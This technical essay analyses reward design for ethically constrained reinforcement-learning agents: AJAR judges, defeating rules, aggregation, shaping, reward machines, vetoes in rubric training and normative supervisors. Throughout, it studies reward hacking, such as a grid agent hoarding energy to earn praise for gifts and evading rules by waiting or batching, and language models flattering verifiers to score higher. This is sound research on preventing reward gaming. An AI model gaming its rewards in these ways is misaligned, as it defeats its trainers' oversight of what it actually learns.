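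Each value also has its own graph, and arguments in different graphs cannot attack each other. This lets designers add or remove a value without checking how its arguments interact with all the others. But the thesis's arguments about storing energy are in the environmental graph and those about giving it away are in the inclusiveness graph, so an existing storage argument cannot cancel an argument about a gift. The designer has to add a new hoarding argument to the inclusiveness graph. That graph has three arguments about gifts, for giving 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and a large gift activates all three. If they all count as praise, the hoarding argument has to attack each of them.

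### What a cancelled argument costs

The effect of a cancellation on the reward depends on the judgement function. Let $p$ and $c$ be the numbers of pro-arguments and con-arguments in the grounded extension. The simplest function is the share of these that are pro-arguments:

$$
J_{\text{simple}} =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{p}{p+c} & \text{if } p+c \neq 0 \\[2ex]
\dfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
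$$

If the gift is the only argument in the agent's favour and there are none against, $J_{\text{simple}} = 1/1 = 1$. If the agent hoarded first, the gift no longer counts, so no arguments remain on either side and the judge returns 1/2, which halves the reward.

If the agent has two other pro-arguments, cancelling the praise does not change its reward. $J_{\text{simple}}$ is $3/3 = 1$ before the cancellation and $2/2 = 1$ afterwards. The judge has correctly rejected the praise for the gift, but the agent still has no reason to stop hoarding. The same happens if the designer attacks only one of the three gift arguments.

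Con-arguments change the cost again. When at least two arguments count, cancelling one pro-argument lowers $J_{\text{simple}}$ by

$$
\frac{p}{p+c} - \frac{p-1}{p+c-1} = \frac{c}{(p+c)(p+c-1)}
$$

With one argument on each side, the reward falls from 1/2 to 0. With three pro-arguments and one con-argument, it falls from 3/4 to 2/3. The penalty for a hoarded gift can therefore range from 0 to 1/2, depending on arguments that may be unrelated to hoarding.

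Chaput's objection to $J_{\text{simple}}$ is that, without con-arguments, an agent with four pro-arguments earns no more than an agent with three. Another function avoids this by comparing the counts with the full graph, which contains $P$ possible pro-arguments and $C$ possible con-arguments:

$$
J_{\text{grad}} = 0.5 + p \cdot \frac{0.5}{P} - c \cdot \frac{0.5}{C}
$$

The reward starts at 0.5, and each surviving argument raises or lowers it by a fixed amount. Cancelling a pro-argument always lowers the reward by $0.5/P$, where $P$ is the number of possible pro-arguments. If there are four, the reduction is 0.125. An agent whose only argument is a gift drops from 0.625 to 0.5, and an agent with three pro-arguments drops from 0.875 to 0.75.

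A weakness of $J_{\text{grad}}$ is that this penalty shrinks as the graph grows. With ten possible pro-arguments, a cancelled gift lowers the reward by only 0.05. A designer who describes good behaviour in more detail therefore also reduces the penalty for each cancellation, unless the defeating rule attacks several arguments at once.

The chapter describes three more functions, and the table shows what each returns before and after the cancellation, assuming four possible pro-arguments and no con-arguments in the extension. In $J_{\text{ratio}}$, $m$ is the largest number of pro- and con-arguments that have survived together so far, which is also 4 here.

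| Function | Formula | Only pro-argument cancelled | One of three pro-arguments cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J_{\text{simple}}$ | $p/(p+c)$, or 1/2 if both are 0 | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 |
| $J_{\text{grad}}$ | $0.5 + 0.5p/P - 0.5c/C$ | 0.625 → 0.5 | 0.875 → 0.75 |
| $J_{\text{diff}}$ | $p/P - c/C$ | 0.25 → 0 | 0.75 → 0.5 |
| $J_{\text{ratio}}$ | $(p^2-c^2)/m$ | 0.25 → 0 | 2.25 → 1 |
| $J_{\text{offset}}$ | $\min\big(1, (1+p)/(1+c)\big)$ | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

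Under $J_{\text{offset}}$, the hoarding rule has no effect in either case. The function returns 1 whenever there are at least as many pro-arguments as con-arguments, even if there are none of either, so losing praise lowers the reward only if the agent already has as many con-arguments as pro-arguments. Under $J_{\text{ratio}}$, the rule does change the reward, but $m$ can rise during training, and the same behaviour then earns less.

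### Four judges, one reward

The learning algorithm needs a single number, so an aggregation function combines the judges' rewards, and this can dilute or hide a cancellation. Chaput tried three aggregation functions. The first takes the average. The second takes the minimum, following a principle from Aristotelian ethics that one should choose the action whose worst consequence is the least immoral. To raise the minimum, an agent has to improve on the value it serves worst.

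The minimum has a drawback that Chaput noticed. If a badly designed graph never returns more than 0.2, the reward stays at 0.2 or less whatever the agent does for the other values. The third function therefore picks one judge's number at random, and favours low numbers. If judge $j$ returns $f_j$, the probability of picking it is

$$
P(j) = \frac{1-f_j}{\sum_k (1-f_k)}
$$

If three judges return 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the function picks the lowest number 75 per cent of the time.

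Suppose the inclusiveness judge uses $J_{\text{simple}}$ and counts only one argument, the gift, while the other three judges each return 0.8. The hoarding rule then changes the reward as follows.

| Aggregation | Gift counts | Gift cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weighted random (mean over many draws) | 0.8 | 0.66 |

The minimum gives the rule the most force here, but if the affordability judge returned 0.3, the reward would be 0.3 with or without the hoarding. The average always includes the cancellation, but only at a quarter of its size. With $J_{\text{grad}}$ and four possible pro-arguments, the penalty is about 0.03, which a slightly better result on another value can offset.

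Alcaraz later restated AJAR for a single agent and added the reward for the agent's main task to the numbers being aggregated. With five numbers instead of four, a cancellation that reduces one judge's reward by 0.5 lowers the average by 0.1. If the task reward is on a larger scale, as with the bicycle's 100 points for reaching the goal, it can outweigh the judges' rewards altogether.

In the talk *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, Chaput (2023) lists the loss of information as a limitation of AJAR, because a single number hides conflicts between values. It also hides why a reward is lower, so the agent cannot tell from a drop of 0.125 whether the judge cancelled the praise for its gift or the agent paid too much for energy.

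### Thresholds

Arguments that are either on or off also make the reward coarse. Suppose a judge praises an agent for consuming no more than 10 per cent above the average. An agent that cuts its consumption from 20 per cent above the average to 12 per cent still gets no praise, so the reward doesn't encourage it to continue. A numerical penalty for every watt-hour above the limit would fall immediately. If the average is 1,000 watt-hours, the agent would be penalised for 20 watt-hours instead of 100. Chaput counts this coarseness as a disadvantage of symbolic judges compared with ordinary reward formulas.

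A defeating rule adds a threshold, because someone has to decide how much storage counts as hoarding. If the limit is half of the agent's range, an agent that reduces its storage from 90 per cent to 60 per cent still loses all its praise for giving. Once it goes below 50 per cent, it gets all the praise back, even if it still stores 49 per cent.

More thresholds would make the steps smaller. For example, moderate hoarding could cancel only the argument for giving 30 per cent, and heavier hoarding all three gift arguments. This works with $J_{\text{grad}}$, but with $J_{\text{simple}}$ and no con-arguments, the reward stays at 1 until every pro-argument is cancelled. Chaput suggests another solution, weighted argument graphs, in which an attack can reduce an argument's weight without eliminating it. A judge could then give partial credit for a gift that followed some hoarding.

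### The rule-based alternative

Before AJAR, *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) built judges from logical rules. The thesis calls this model LAJIMA. Each judge labels each of the six parts of an action as moral, immoral or neutral. For example, buying up to 100 W supports independence from the national grid, and buying more works against it. If one rule supports a part of the action and another condemns it, the judge labels that part immoral.

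Each judge's number is its count of moral labels divided by its count of moral and immoral labels, or 1/2 if all the labels are neutral. The reward is the average of the judges' numbers. In Chaput's example with three-part actions, one judge labels one part moral and two neutral, which gives 1. Another labels one part moral and two immoral, which gives 1/3, so the agent receives 2/3.

LAJIMA has no attacks, so exceptions have to go inside the rules. Its inclusiveness judge, for instance, approves of giving energy only if the grid's equity is below 0.9 and a measure of the agent's own exclusion is below 0.5. To deal with hoarding, a designer could add the condition "and stored little at the previous step". Any exception to this condition would have to go into the rule too. In AJAR, the condition and each exception would be separate arguments, and one argument can attack several others.

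A LAJIMA judge receives only the agent's own observations and actions, whereas an AJAR judge can compare the agent with every other agent on the grid. This makes its judgements more accurate, but requires households to share more data about their energy use.

### The smart-grid experiments

Chaput tested both models on a small grid with 20 households, 5 offices and 1 school, and on a medium grid with 80 households, 20 offices and 1 school. Some scenarios used the buildings' energy needs for every hour of a year, and others used an average day. The agents learned with Q-SOM or Q-DSOM, two algorithms based on Q-learning that group similar observations and similar actions so that they can store a value for each pair of groups. Chaput ran each scenario 10 times.

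In some scenarios, all four judges were active throughout. Others began with only the affordability judge, and one more judge joined at each of steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. Others began with all four judges, and one left at each of those steps. Adding and removing judges tested whether agents could adapt when society's values changed.

With AJAR, the agents' average reward at the end of the simulation was above 0.9 in every scenario and with every combination of judgement and aggregation function. $J_{\text{simple}}$, $J_{\text{grad}}$ and $J_{\text{offset}}$ seemed to give slightly higher rewards than the other two functions. Chaput did not tune the learning algorithms for these rewards or compare them with others, because the aim was only to show that agents can learn from such judges, which the results support.

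The scores are weaker evidence of how well the agents behaved, because a score above 0.9 means different things under different functions. With $J_{\text{grad}}$ and the average, it requires more than 80 per cent of the possible pro-arguments to survive on average. With $J_{\text{offset}}$, an agent can score 1 with no pro-arguments, so high scores may show only that the function makes them easy to get.

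With LAJIMA, Chaput also ran each judge on its own. The agents scored nearly 1 on affordability and on security of supply, but only about 0.5 on inclusiveness, which Chaput took as a sign that inclusiveness is harder to learn. The rules in the thesis's appendix suggest that the 0.5 could instead come from a fair grid. If equity is at least 0.9 and the agent's exclusion is below 0.5, none of the inclusiveness rules applies, so all six labels are neutral and the judge returns 0.5, the same score an agent that had learned nothing would get.

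The comparison with AJAR's scores is also not like-for-like, because AJAR's inclusiveness judge uses different criteria and, in these experiments, always determined the reward jointly with other judges.

None of this tests the hoarding rule. Chaput calls the hoarding agent a fictional example, and none of the four argument graphs in the appendix contains an argument about what an agent did at the previous step. The environmental graph has arguments for storing 25 or 50 per cent, but they concern the current step and cannot affect praise in the inclusiveness graph. The scores would not have revealed hoarding either, because they are averages of the judges' own rewards, and an agent that hoarded energy and was then praised for giving it away would have raised its score. A proper test would train agents with and without the new argument and compare how much energy they store before giving.

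*Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) presents a two-year follow-up project by AJAR's developers to improve the framework with graded arguments and explain its rewards to non-experts. The presentation gives reward hacking as one reason for making rewards explainable, but it reports no test of a defeating rule. The new test environment is a simulated garden in which agents plant and sell flowers while trying to limit pollution and preserve biodiversity. In January 2026 it still used ordinary numerical rewards, and the team had not yet designed the argument graphs.

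## When cancelling a reward changes the best policy

Cancelling an agent's praise for hoarded gifts changes its best policy only if that policy included hoarding and every way of hoarding now earns less than not hoarding at all. The second condition is hard to meet because an agent can choose when to hoard and when to give. In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, Chaput expects that an agent which loses this praise will have to stop hoarding to earn more, but whether it stops depends on what else it can do.

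### A small model of hoarding

A small model makes this concrete. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the smart-grid experiments. At each step, the agent does one of three things:

- use energy steadily, which earns 0.6;
- hoard one unit of energy, which earns 0.4;
- give away one hoarded unit, which earns 1.0, or 0.5 if the judge cancels the praise.

One hoard funds one gift, and the agent seeks the highest average reward per step over a long run.

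Without a defeating rule, the agent alternates between hoarding and giving. This averages (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7, which is better than steady use. If the judge cancels the praise for any gift that comes straight after a hoard, alternating averages (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45. That is worse than steady use, so the agent has a reason to stop alternating.

A smaller cancellation might not change the best policy. Hoarding and then giving takes two steps, and two steps of steady use earn 1.2, so steady use is better only if the cancelled gift earns less than 0.8. With the judgement function $J_{\text{grad}}$ and four possible pro-arguments, cancelling one argument lowers the gift's reward by 0.125, to 0.875. The routine would then average about 0.64 per step, compared with 0.6 for steady use, and the agent would keep hoarding even though the judge had correctly rejected the praise.

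### Waiting and batching

The rule so far covers only the previous step. The agent can therefore hoard, use energy steadily for one step, and then earn full praise for giving. This cycle yields an average reward of (0.4 + 0.6 + 1.0)/3 ≈ 0.67 per step, almost as much as before the rule.

The designer could make the rule cover the last $m$ steps. The agent then hoards, behaves well for $m$ steps, and gives. Its average is

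$$\frac{0.4 + 0.6m + 1.0}{m+2} = 0.6 + \frac{0.2}{m+2}$$

This is always above 0.6. A longer memory spreads the same gain of 0.2 over more steps but does not remove it.

The agent can also share one waiting period among many gifts. If it hoards $n$ times in a row, waits $m$ steps, and then gives $n$ times in a row, it averages

$$\frac{1.4n + 0.6m}{2n+m} = 0.6 + \frac{0.2n}{2n+m}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches 0.7, the average without any rule.

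| Steps the rule covers | 1 hoard per cycle | 10 hoards per cycle | 100 hoards per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.629 | 0.680 | 0.698 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.650 | 0.691 |
| 100 | 0.602 | 0.617 | 0.667 |

In practice, the size of the battery limits $n$. But batching may harm the neighbours more than the original routine did, because the agent's best policy under the rule is to fill its battery completely and hold the energy for $m$ steps before returning any. Without the rule, the agent never holds more than one unit.

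The pair of actions earns 1.4, which is 0.2 more than two steps of steady use. This gain disappears only if hoarding earns 0.2 or less, and then the agent would have had no reason to hoard even without a rule. So for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, a rule with a fixed look-back period changes how the agent hoards, but prevents hoarding only where it had no advantage to begin with.

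If the agent discounts future reward, the designer can remove the incentive to hoard by making the rule cover enough steps. Compared with steady use, hoarding reduces reward by 0.2 now, and the gift adds 0.4 after $m+1$ steps. Hoarding is better only if $0.4\gamma^{m+1} > 0.2$, or $\gamma^{m+1} > 1/2$. The rule therefore has to cover at least six steps with a discount factor of 0.9, and at least 68 with 0.99. Batching doesn't help the agent once the rule is this long, because it lengthens the delay between each hoard and its gift.

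This analysis concerns the best policy, which a learning agent may never find. Q-learning is certain to reach it only in the limit, and only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. When the rule covers 20 steps, an agent gains less than 0.01 per step by waiting, and ordinary variation in the grid's rewards could easily hide that gain. A long look-back period may therefore work in practice, but the designer would be relying on the agent failing to learn the best policy.

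### Cancel, penalise or count net giving

The designer can also act on the hoarding itself, for example with a fixed penalty. A penalty of 0.3 reduces the reward for hoarding from 0.4 to 0.1, so a hoard and a gift together earn 1.1, less than two steps of steady use.

Another remedy is to reward only net giving, meaning gifts minus hoards. The praise for a gift is worth 0.5, so the judge deducts 0.5 when the agent hoards a unit and adds 0.5 when the agent gives it away. Hoarding then earns −0.1, giving earns 1.0, and doing both earns 0.9.

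The table compares average rewards per step. The rule that cancels praise covers three steps here.

| Behaviour | No rule | Cancel the praise | Penalise hoarding | Pay for net giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady use | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hoard, give | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Hoard, wait 3 steps, give | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hoard 10 times, wait 3 steps, give 10 times | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

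Cancelling the reward is the only remedy under which some way of hoarding earns more reward than steady use. The other two penalise the agent at the moment it hoards, so nothing it does later can avoid the penalty.

Cancellation has the advantage of affecting only the combination of hoarding and giving. A household that fills its battery before a storm and uses the energy itself still earns 0.4 for storing it. A fixed penalty would apply equally to that household and to one that hoards energy to earn praise for giving it away. The penalty needed also depends on the reward for a gift. It has to exceed 0.2 in this model, but 0.5 if the designer later raises that reward to 1.3 to encourage generosity.

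Rewarding net giving solves the problem of sizing the deduction, because the deduction always equals the praise that the hoard can earn. If a gift earns 1.3, its praise is worth 0.8, so hoarding earns 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and hoarding and giving together still earn 0.9. The household preparing for a storm is also safe if the judge returns the deduction whenever stored energy leaves the battery, either as a gift or for the household's own use.

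### Why the terms cancel around a cycle

This version of net giving is an instance of potential-based reward shaping. Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose paper Klassen's slides present, showed which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy.

The simplest case is the bicycle that rolled back and forth near its goal to collect bonuses. Klassen repairs this by giving each position a potential, a number that measures how promising it is. Positions 1 to 4 have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Each move earns −1 plus a bonus equal to the change in potential. Moving right therefore earns −1 + 3 = 2, and moving left earns −1 − 3 = −4. Rolling back one position and returning loses 2 points in total, the same as with no bonus.

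With discounting, the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of $s$. Over a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, each potential after the first enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. These pairs cancel, leaving only the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

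Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the sum around any cycle that returns to its starting state is zero. With discounting, if the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as the run gets longer, so the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy.

In the hoarding model, the potential is $\Phi = -0.5b$, where $b$ is the number of units in the battery. Without discounting, hoarding one unit changes the potential by −0.5 and giving it away changes the potential by +0.5, as in the rule above. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a battery that starts empty, the formula gives −0.45 for hoarding the unit, 0.05 for each step of waiting and 0.5 for giving it away. If the agent waits one step, the discounted total is −0.45 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0. Longer waits also give 0, because the reward for each extra step of waiting exactly offsets the extra discounting of the 0.5.

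The proof that the best policy survives is short. Start with the equation that defines the best Q-values in the original problem, and subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. After rearranging, the result is the same equation for the problem with the bonus, and its solution is

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The bonus shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all by a positive factor, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who wants to use another kind of bonus therefore needs to know something about the environment.

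Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that these bonuses have the same effect as changing the agent's initial Q-values. Suppose two Q-learning agents have the same experiences, but one receives the bonuses and the other instead has each state's potential added to its initial Q-values. Both agents update their Q-values by the same amounts at every step. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided that their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, as in nearly all common methods. Rewarding net giving is therefore equivalent to lowering the agent's initial Q-values by 0.5 for each unit in its battery.

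This result means that a designer cannot make an agent generous with praise that comes from a potential, because such praise cannot change the best policy. Suppose a solar panel puts one unit of energy into the battery without the agent hoarding any. Without praise, giving the unit away earns 0.5 and using it at home earns 0.6. Both options empty the battery, so the potential adds 0.5 to each. Giving then earns 1.0 and using earns 1.1, so the agent still keeps the energy for itself.

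To reward honest gifts, the designer has to exempt solar energy from the deduction. Giving the unit then earns 1.0 and using it earns 0.6, so the agent gives. But this praise no longer comes from a potential over the battery level, so the guarantee no longer holds. An agent that could pass off hoarded energy as solar energy would again earn praise for it.

### Rules about the past need memory

Some of these rules depend on what the agent did earlier, but the rewards in a Markov decision process depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. If a gift earns 0.5 shortly after a hoard and 1.0 later, and the state includes only the battery level, then the same action in the same state earns different rewards. The agent's Q-value for giving ends up somewhere between the correct values for the two cases, so it is wrong in both.

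Ng, Harada and Russell faced a similar problem in one of their experiments, where an agent had to visit numbered flags in order. The agent's position alone didn't show which flags it had already collected, so they added this information to the state.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general method for this. A reward machine is a small program with a finite number of states. After each step, a labelling function identifies which events just happened, such as "picked up coffee" or "broke a decoration". The machine then moves to its next state and outputs a reward.

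In one example, an agent moves around an office and receives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee without breaking any decorations. The reward machine stays in its first state until the agent has the coffee, then moves to a second state, in which reaching the office gives the reward. If the agent steps on a decoration at any point, the machine ends the task with no reward. This acts as a defeating rule for the whole delivery, even if the coffee arrives.

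A machine for the hoarding rule needs only a countdown:

- When the agent hoards, the machine sets the countdown to $m$.
- After any other action, it lowers the countdown by 1, stopping at 0.
- A gift earns 1.0 if the countdown stands at 0 and 0.5 otherwise.

The rewards still depend on the past, but only through the countdown. If the agent sees the countdown as well as the battery level, its problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again, and standard Q-learning works. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes the corresponding point for agents that receive observations instead of the full state, as long as the machine's state is exact. The agent, as well as the judge, needs access to the relevant part of the log of past actions.

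However, an agent that can see the countdown can see when hoarding stops counting against it. Toro Icarte and colleagues go further and show the agent the reward function. One of their methods uses each real step to work out what reward the machine would have given in its other states. In their experiments, this kind of access helped agents learn from fewer steps and find better policies. Under the hoarding rule, an agent could use a single gift to learn what reward the gift would have brought at every value of the countdown, so it would learn both the rule and the way around it sooner.

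Hiding the countdown is not a reliable defence. Suppose the rule covers only the previous step, and the agent sees only whether its one-unit battery is full. An agent that always acts the same way at a given battery level can earn at most 0.6 per step. But an agent that can act at random could wait with probability 0.8 and give with probability 0.2 whenever its battery is full. One gift in five would then come straight after a hoard and earn 0.5, and the others would earn 1.0. An average cycle would last six steps and earn 3.7, or about 0.62 per step. This is more than steady use earns, but less than the 0.67 per step the agent could earn if it saw the countdown.

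The machine can use its memory better by counting energy instead of time. It adds 1 when the agent hoards a unit and subtracts 1 when the agent gives one away, and a gift earns only 0.5 while the count is above zero. Waiting and batching no longer help, because each hoard cancels the praise for one gift, no matter when that gift comes. A hoard and a gift together earn 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, the same total as with the deduction for hoarding. A battery that holds $B$ units requires $B+1$ machine states. If the battery had no limit, no reward machine could do this, because a finite machine cannot count indefinitely.

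Reward machines also always give the same reward for the same events in the same machine state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that they therefore cannot represent noisy rewards, and extends them so that they can. This matters for AJAR's weighted random aggregation, which can give identical behaviour different rewards from one step to the next.

### Multiplying by zero

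The harshest form of cancellation is a veto, which multiplies the whole reward by zero if the agent has broken a rule. In the hoarding model, a vetoed gift earns 0, and hoarding followed immediately by giving averages only 0.2. But an agent that waits until the rule no longer applies avoids the veto and still averages 0.6 + 0.2/(m+2), as it did under the milder rule.

Alcaraz raises two objections to vetoes. The first is that zero is better than a negative reward. If riding on the grass were forbidden and a veto set the reward for such moves to 0, the bicycle would receive 0 instead of its usual −1 for every move on the grass. The second is that a veto penalises two offences no more than one, since $n \times 0 \times 0$ is the same as $n \times 0$. Once an agent has committed one offence, the veto gives it no reason to avoid a second.

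Multiplying the reward by a fraction resolves only one of these objections. If each offence halves the reward, a reward of 10 falls to 5 after one offence and to 2.5 after two, so the second offence also lowers the reward. But an offence still raises a negative reward, for example from −1 to −0.5.

Designers can avoid the first objection by keeping every reward at zero or above, for instance by adding a constant to all of them, but this can change the best policy in tasks that end. If the agent riding the bicycle earned 1 point for every move instead of losing 1, it would have a reason to delay reaching the goal.

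Alcaraz also rejects subtracting a penalty for each violation. This meets both objections, but if the task reward has no upper limit, the agent may find a reward large enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. Alcaraz therefore counts violations separately from the reward.

### Vetoes in training language models

Vetoes are better suited to language models that learn from rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response when no program can simply check the answer. Another language model, the verifier, usually decides which criteria the response meets. A common approach is to add up the points for those criteria, according to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026).

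If the reward is a sum of points, breaking a rule can increase it. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria for quality and one rule against flattering the verifier, each worth 1 point. An honest response meets seven of the quality criteria and keeps the rule, so it scores 8. A flattering response gets the verifier to credit it with nine of the quality criteria. Even if the verifier detects the flattery and withholds the point for the rule, the response scores 9, so training favours it.

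*CARE* (2026), a method that revises rubrics during training, uses a veto to prevent this. It separates general quality criteria from constraints against reward hacking, and multiplies the rubric reward by the verdict on every constraint:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y)\prod_{k} s_k(y)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the ordinary rubric reward for response $y$, and $s_k(y)$ is 1 if the response satisfies constraint $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The flattering response now scores 0 and the honest one still scores 8.

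The verifier only has to catch more than one case of flattery in five. Unnoticed flattery would score 10, so a model that flatters can expect 10 points multiplied by its chance of escaping notice, which is then less than 8. *CARE* describes hacking as "categorically unprofitable" under the veto, but that is true only of hacks that some constraint describes and the verifier detects often enough. A fixed list of constraints would leave other hacks open, but *CARE* adds constraints as it adaptively revises the rubric.

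A veto also magnifies the verifier's mistakes. If there are five constraints and the verifier wrongly finds a violation of each in 5 per cent of good responses, independently of the others, then only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent of good responses keep their reward, and the other 23 per cent lose all of it. With a sum, the same mistakes would lower a good response's reward by a quarter of a point on average.

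Alcaraz's first objection does not apply here as long as rubric scores start at zero, but the second does. A response that breaks three constraints scores the same as one that breaks a single constraint, so a model gets no extra reward for learning to keep two more of them. If every response it produces early in training breaks at least one constraint, they all score 0 and the reward gives no information about which are better.

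*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, cancels the reward only for a confirmed "pitfall", a specific failure listed in the rubric as something to avoid. Ordinary criteria earn partial credit in proportion to their importance, and the program combines this credit with a reward for a correct final answer. A confirmed pitfall removes both, even if the answer is correct. The verifier receives the response and the criterion but not the image, so the criterion's text must contain whatever the verifier needs to recognise the failure.

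Calling a criterion essential doesn't make it a veto. In the rubric-writing instructions of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), essential criteria are those whose "omission invalidates the response", but every criterion also gets a numerical weight. If a training program only adds up the weights, a response that omits something essential loses points but still counts as valid. The item-response model of Yazdani and colleagues is even further from a veto. It estimates a single underlying quality from the pattern of verdicts, so one failed criterion lowers the estimate without overriding the rest.

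*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) starts from the observation that models tend to hack the reward when trained for long enough. It uses deterministic checks where possible, shows the verifier only the context it needs for each criterion, and combines the scores in a hierarchy that treats critical violations separately, such as repetitive text and switching between languages. These two violations are good candidates for a veto because an ordinary program can detect many cases of both, which reduces the risk of mistakenly cancelling the reward for a good response.

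There is little evidence that vetoes themselves improve training. *CARE* cites Huang and colleagues (2025) and He and colleagues (2026) for the claim that similar vetoes have proved effective, but a method that includes a veto can succeed for other reasons. *CARE* introduces the constraints and the veto together, so comparing it with the original rubric would not show which change made the difference. A fair test would be to train three copies of the same model: one with the original rubric, one with the constraints added as ordinary points, and one with the constraints as vetoes. The difference between the last two would be the effect of the veto.

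## Suspending a norm: judges that count violations

Fines and cancelled praise are combined with the task reward into one number, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them. In another design, the judge reports only whether the agent violated a norm, and the agent learns to predict its violations and its reward separately. A defeating rule then acts on the norm itself, so the judge reports no violation while an exception suspends the norm.

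### A theorem prover as a filter

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori built a normative supervisor, a program that stands between an agent and its actions. As Neufeld describes it, the supervisor does the following before each move:

1. It translates the current state into facts, such as the positions of the ghosts in a game of Pac-Man, and adds the norms as rules of defeasible deontic logic.
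2. It adds rules stating that the agent can take only one action at a time, so that a duty to do one thing forbids everything else.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are forbidden. If an exception defeats a ban, the ban is not provable and the action stays available.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the best of the rest. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores them by how much of the normative system each one violates and offers the least bad.

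The supervisor needs labels for the current state but no model of what will happen next. This makes it easy to attach to an existing agent, but it also means the supervisor cannot plan ahead. In Neufeld's example, a car follows a road that runs through private property. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary and it has to turn back, although it could have taken another route from the start. A permitted action can also lead to a state in which every action is forbidden, and the supervisor does not prevent this.

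### Learning to expect violations

Neufeld's 2022 method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, uses the same theorem prover to give feedback. The agent may take any action, and the judge sends it a second signal alongside the reward:

$$
R_V(s,a) =
\begin{cases}
-1 & \text{if the prover derives that } a \text{ is forbidden in } s \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The agent learns two Q-functions. $Q_R$ estimates future reward, and $Q_V$ estimates future violations as zero or a negative number. Because Q-learning passes values back to earlier states, a violation ten steps ahead lowers the $Q_V$ of the actions that lead to it. The car can therefore learn to start avoiding the private road before it reaches the boundary.

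The agent then chooses by thresholded lexicographic selection, which needs a threshold $C$ for violations:

1. Start with all the actions available in the current state.
2. Keep the actions whose $Q_V$ is at least $C$. If there are none, keep those with the highest $Q_V$.
3. From the actions that remain, take the one with the highest $Q_R$.

With $C = 0$, the agent always minimises expected violations first, because $Q_V$ is never above zero. With $C = -0.5$, it ignores differences in $Q_V$ between actions with at most 0.5 expected violations.

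Alcaraz gives the example of a taxi whose customer is waiting by the road. The taxi may not stop on the road because there is a car park nearby, and the speed limit is 50 km/h.

| Action | $Q_R$ | $Q_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

With $C = 0$, step 2 eliminates stopping and speeding. The taxi then drives at 50 km/h, which has the higher reward of the two remaining actions.

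### Penalty or priority

Suppose the same taxi has only one Q-function and loses points for each violation. With a penalty of 30, stopping on the road is worth 100 − 30 = 70, more than the 60 for driving at the limit, so the taxi stops. The penalty has to exceed 40 to prevent this. If the taxi company later adds 400 points for picking customers up on the spot, stopping is worth 500 before the penalty, which then has to exceed 440.

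| Reward for stopping | Fine of 30 | Fine of 50 | Violations ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | stops on the road | drives at 50 km/h | drives at 50 km/h |
| 500 | stops on the road | stops on the road | drives at 50 km/h |

Under the ranking, the reward for stopping makes no difference, because the action is gone before the agent compares rewards.

Some researchers want agents to make this trade. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, describe a program that plans the response to an earthquake. A plan earns 25 points for running a hospital and 18 for organising a survivors' camp. It loses 5 points for building a shelter too soon after a shock and 10 for failing to stop the water supply after someone detects poison in it. The program picks the plan with the highest total, which Shams and colleagues think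 justifies an occasional violation. But if the hospital can open only by continuing to use the poisoned supply, that plan still earns 25 − 10 = 15 points, and the program ranks it above having no hospital. The 10-point penalty was meant to express how serious the violation is, but it does so only relative to the 25 points for the hospital.

A large enough penalty can match the ranking. Neufeld also tested an agent that maximises the weighted sum $Q_R + wQ_V$, and cites a proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a sufficient weight $w$ exists whenever some policy minimises violations from every state. In the taxi example, any $w$ above 40 is large enough. The designer still has to find that weight, and find it again whenever the rewards change.

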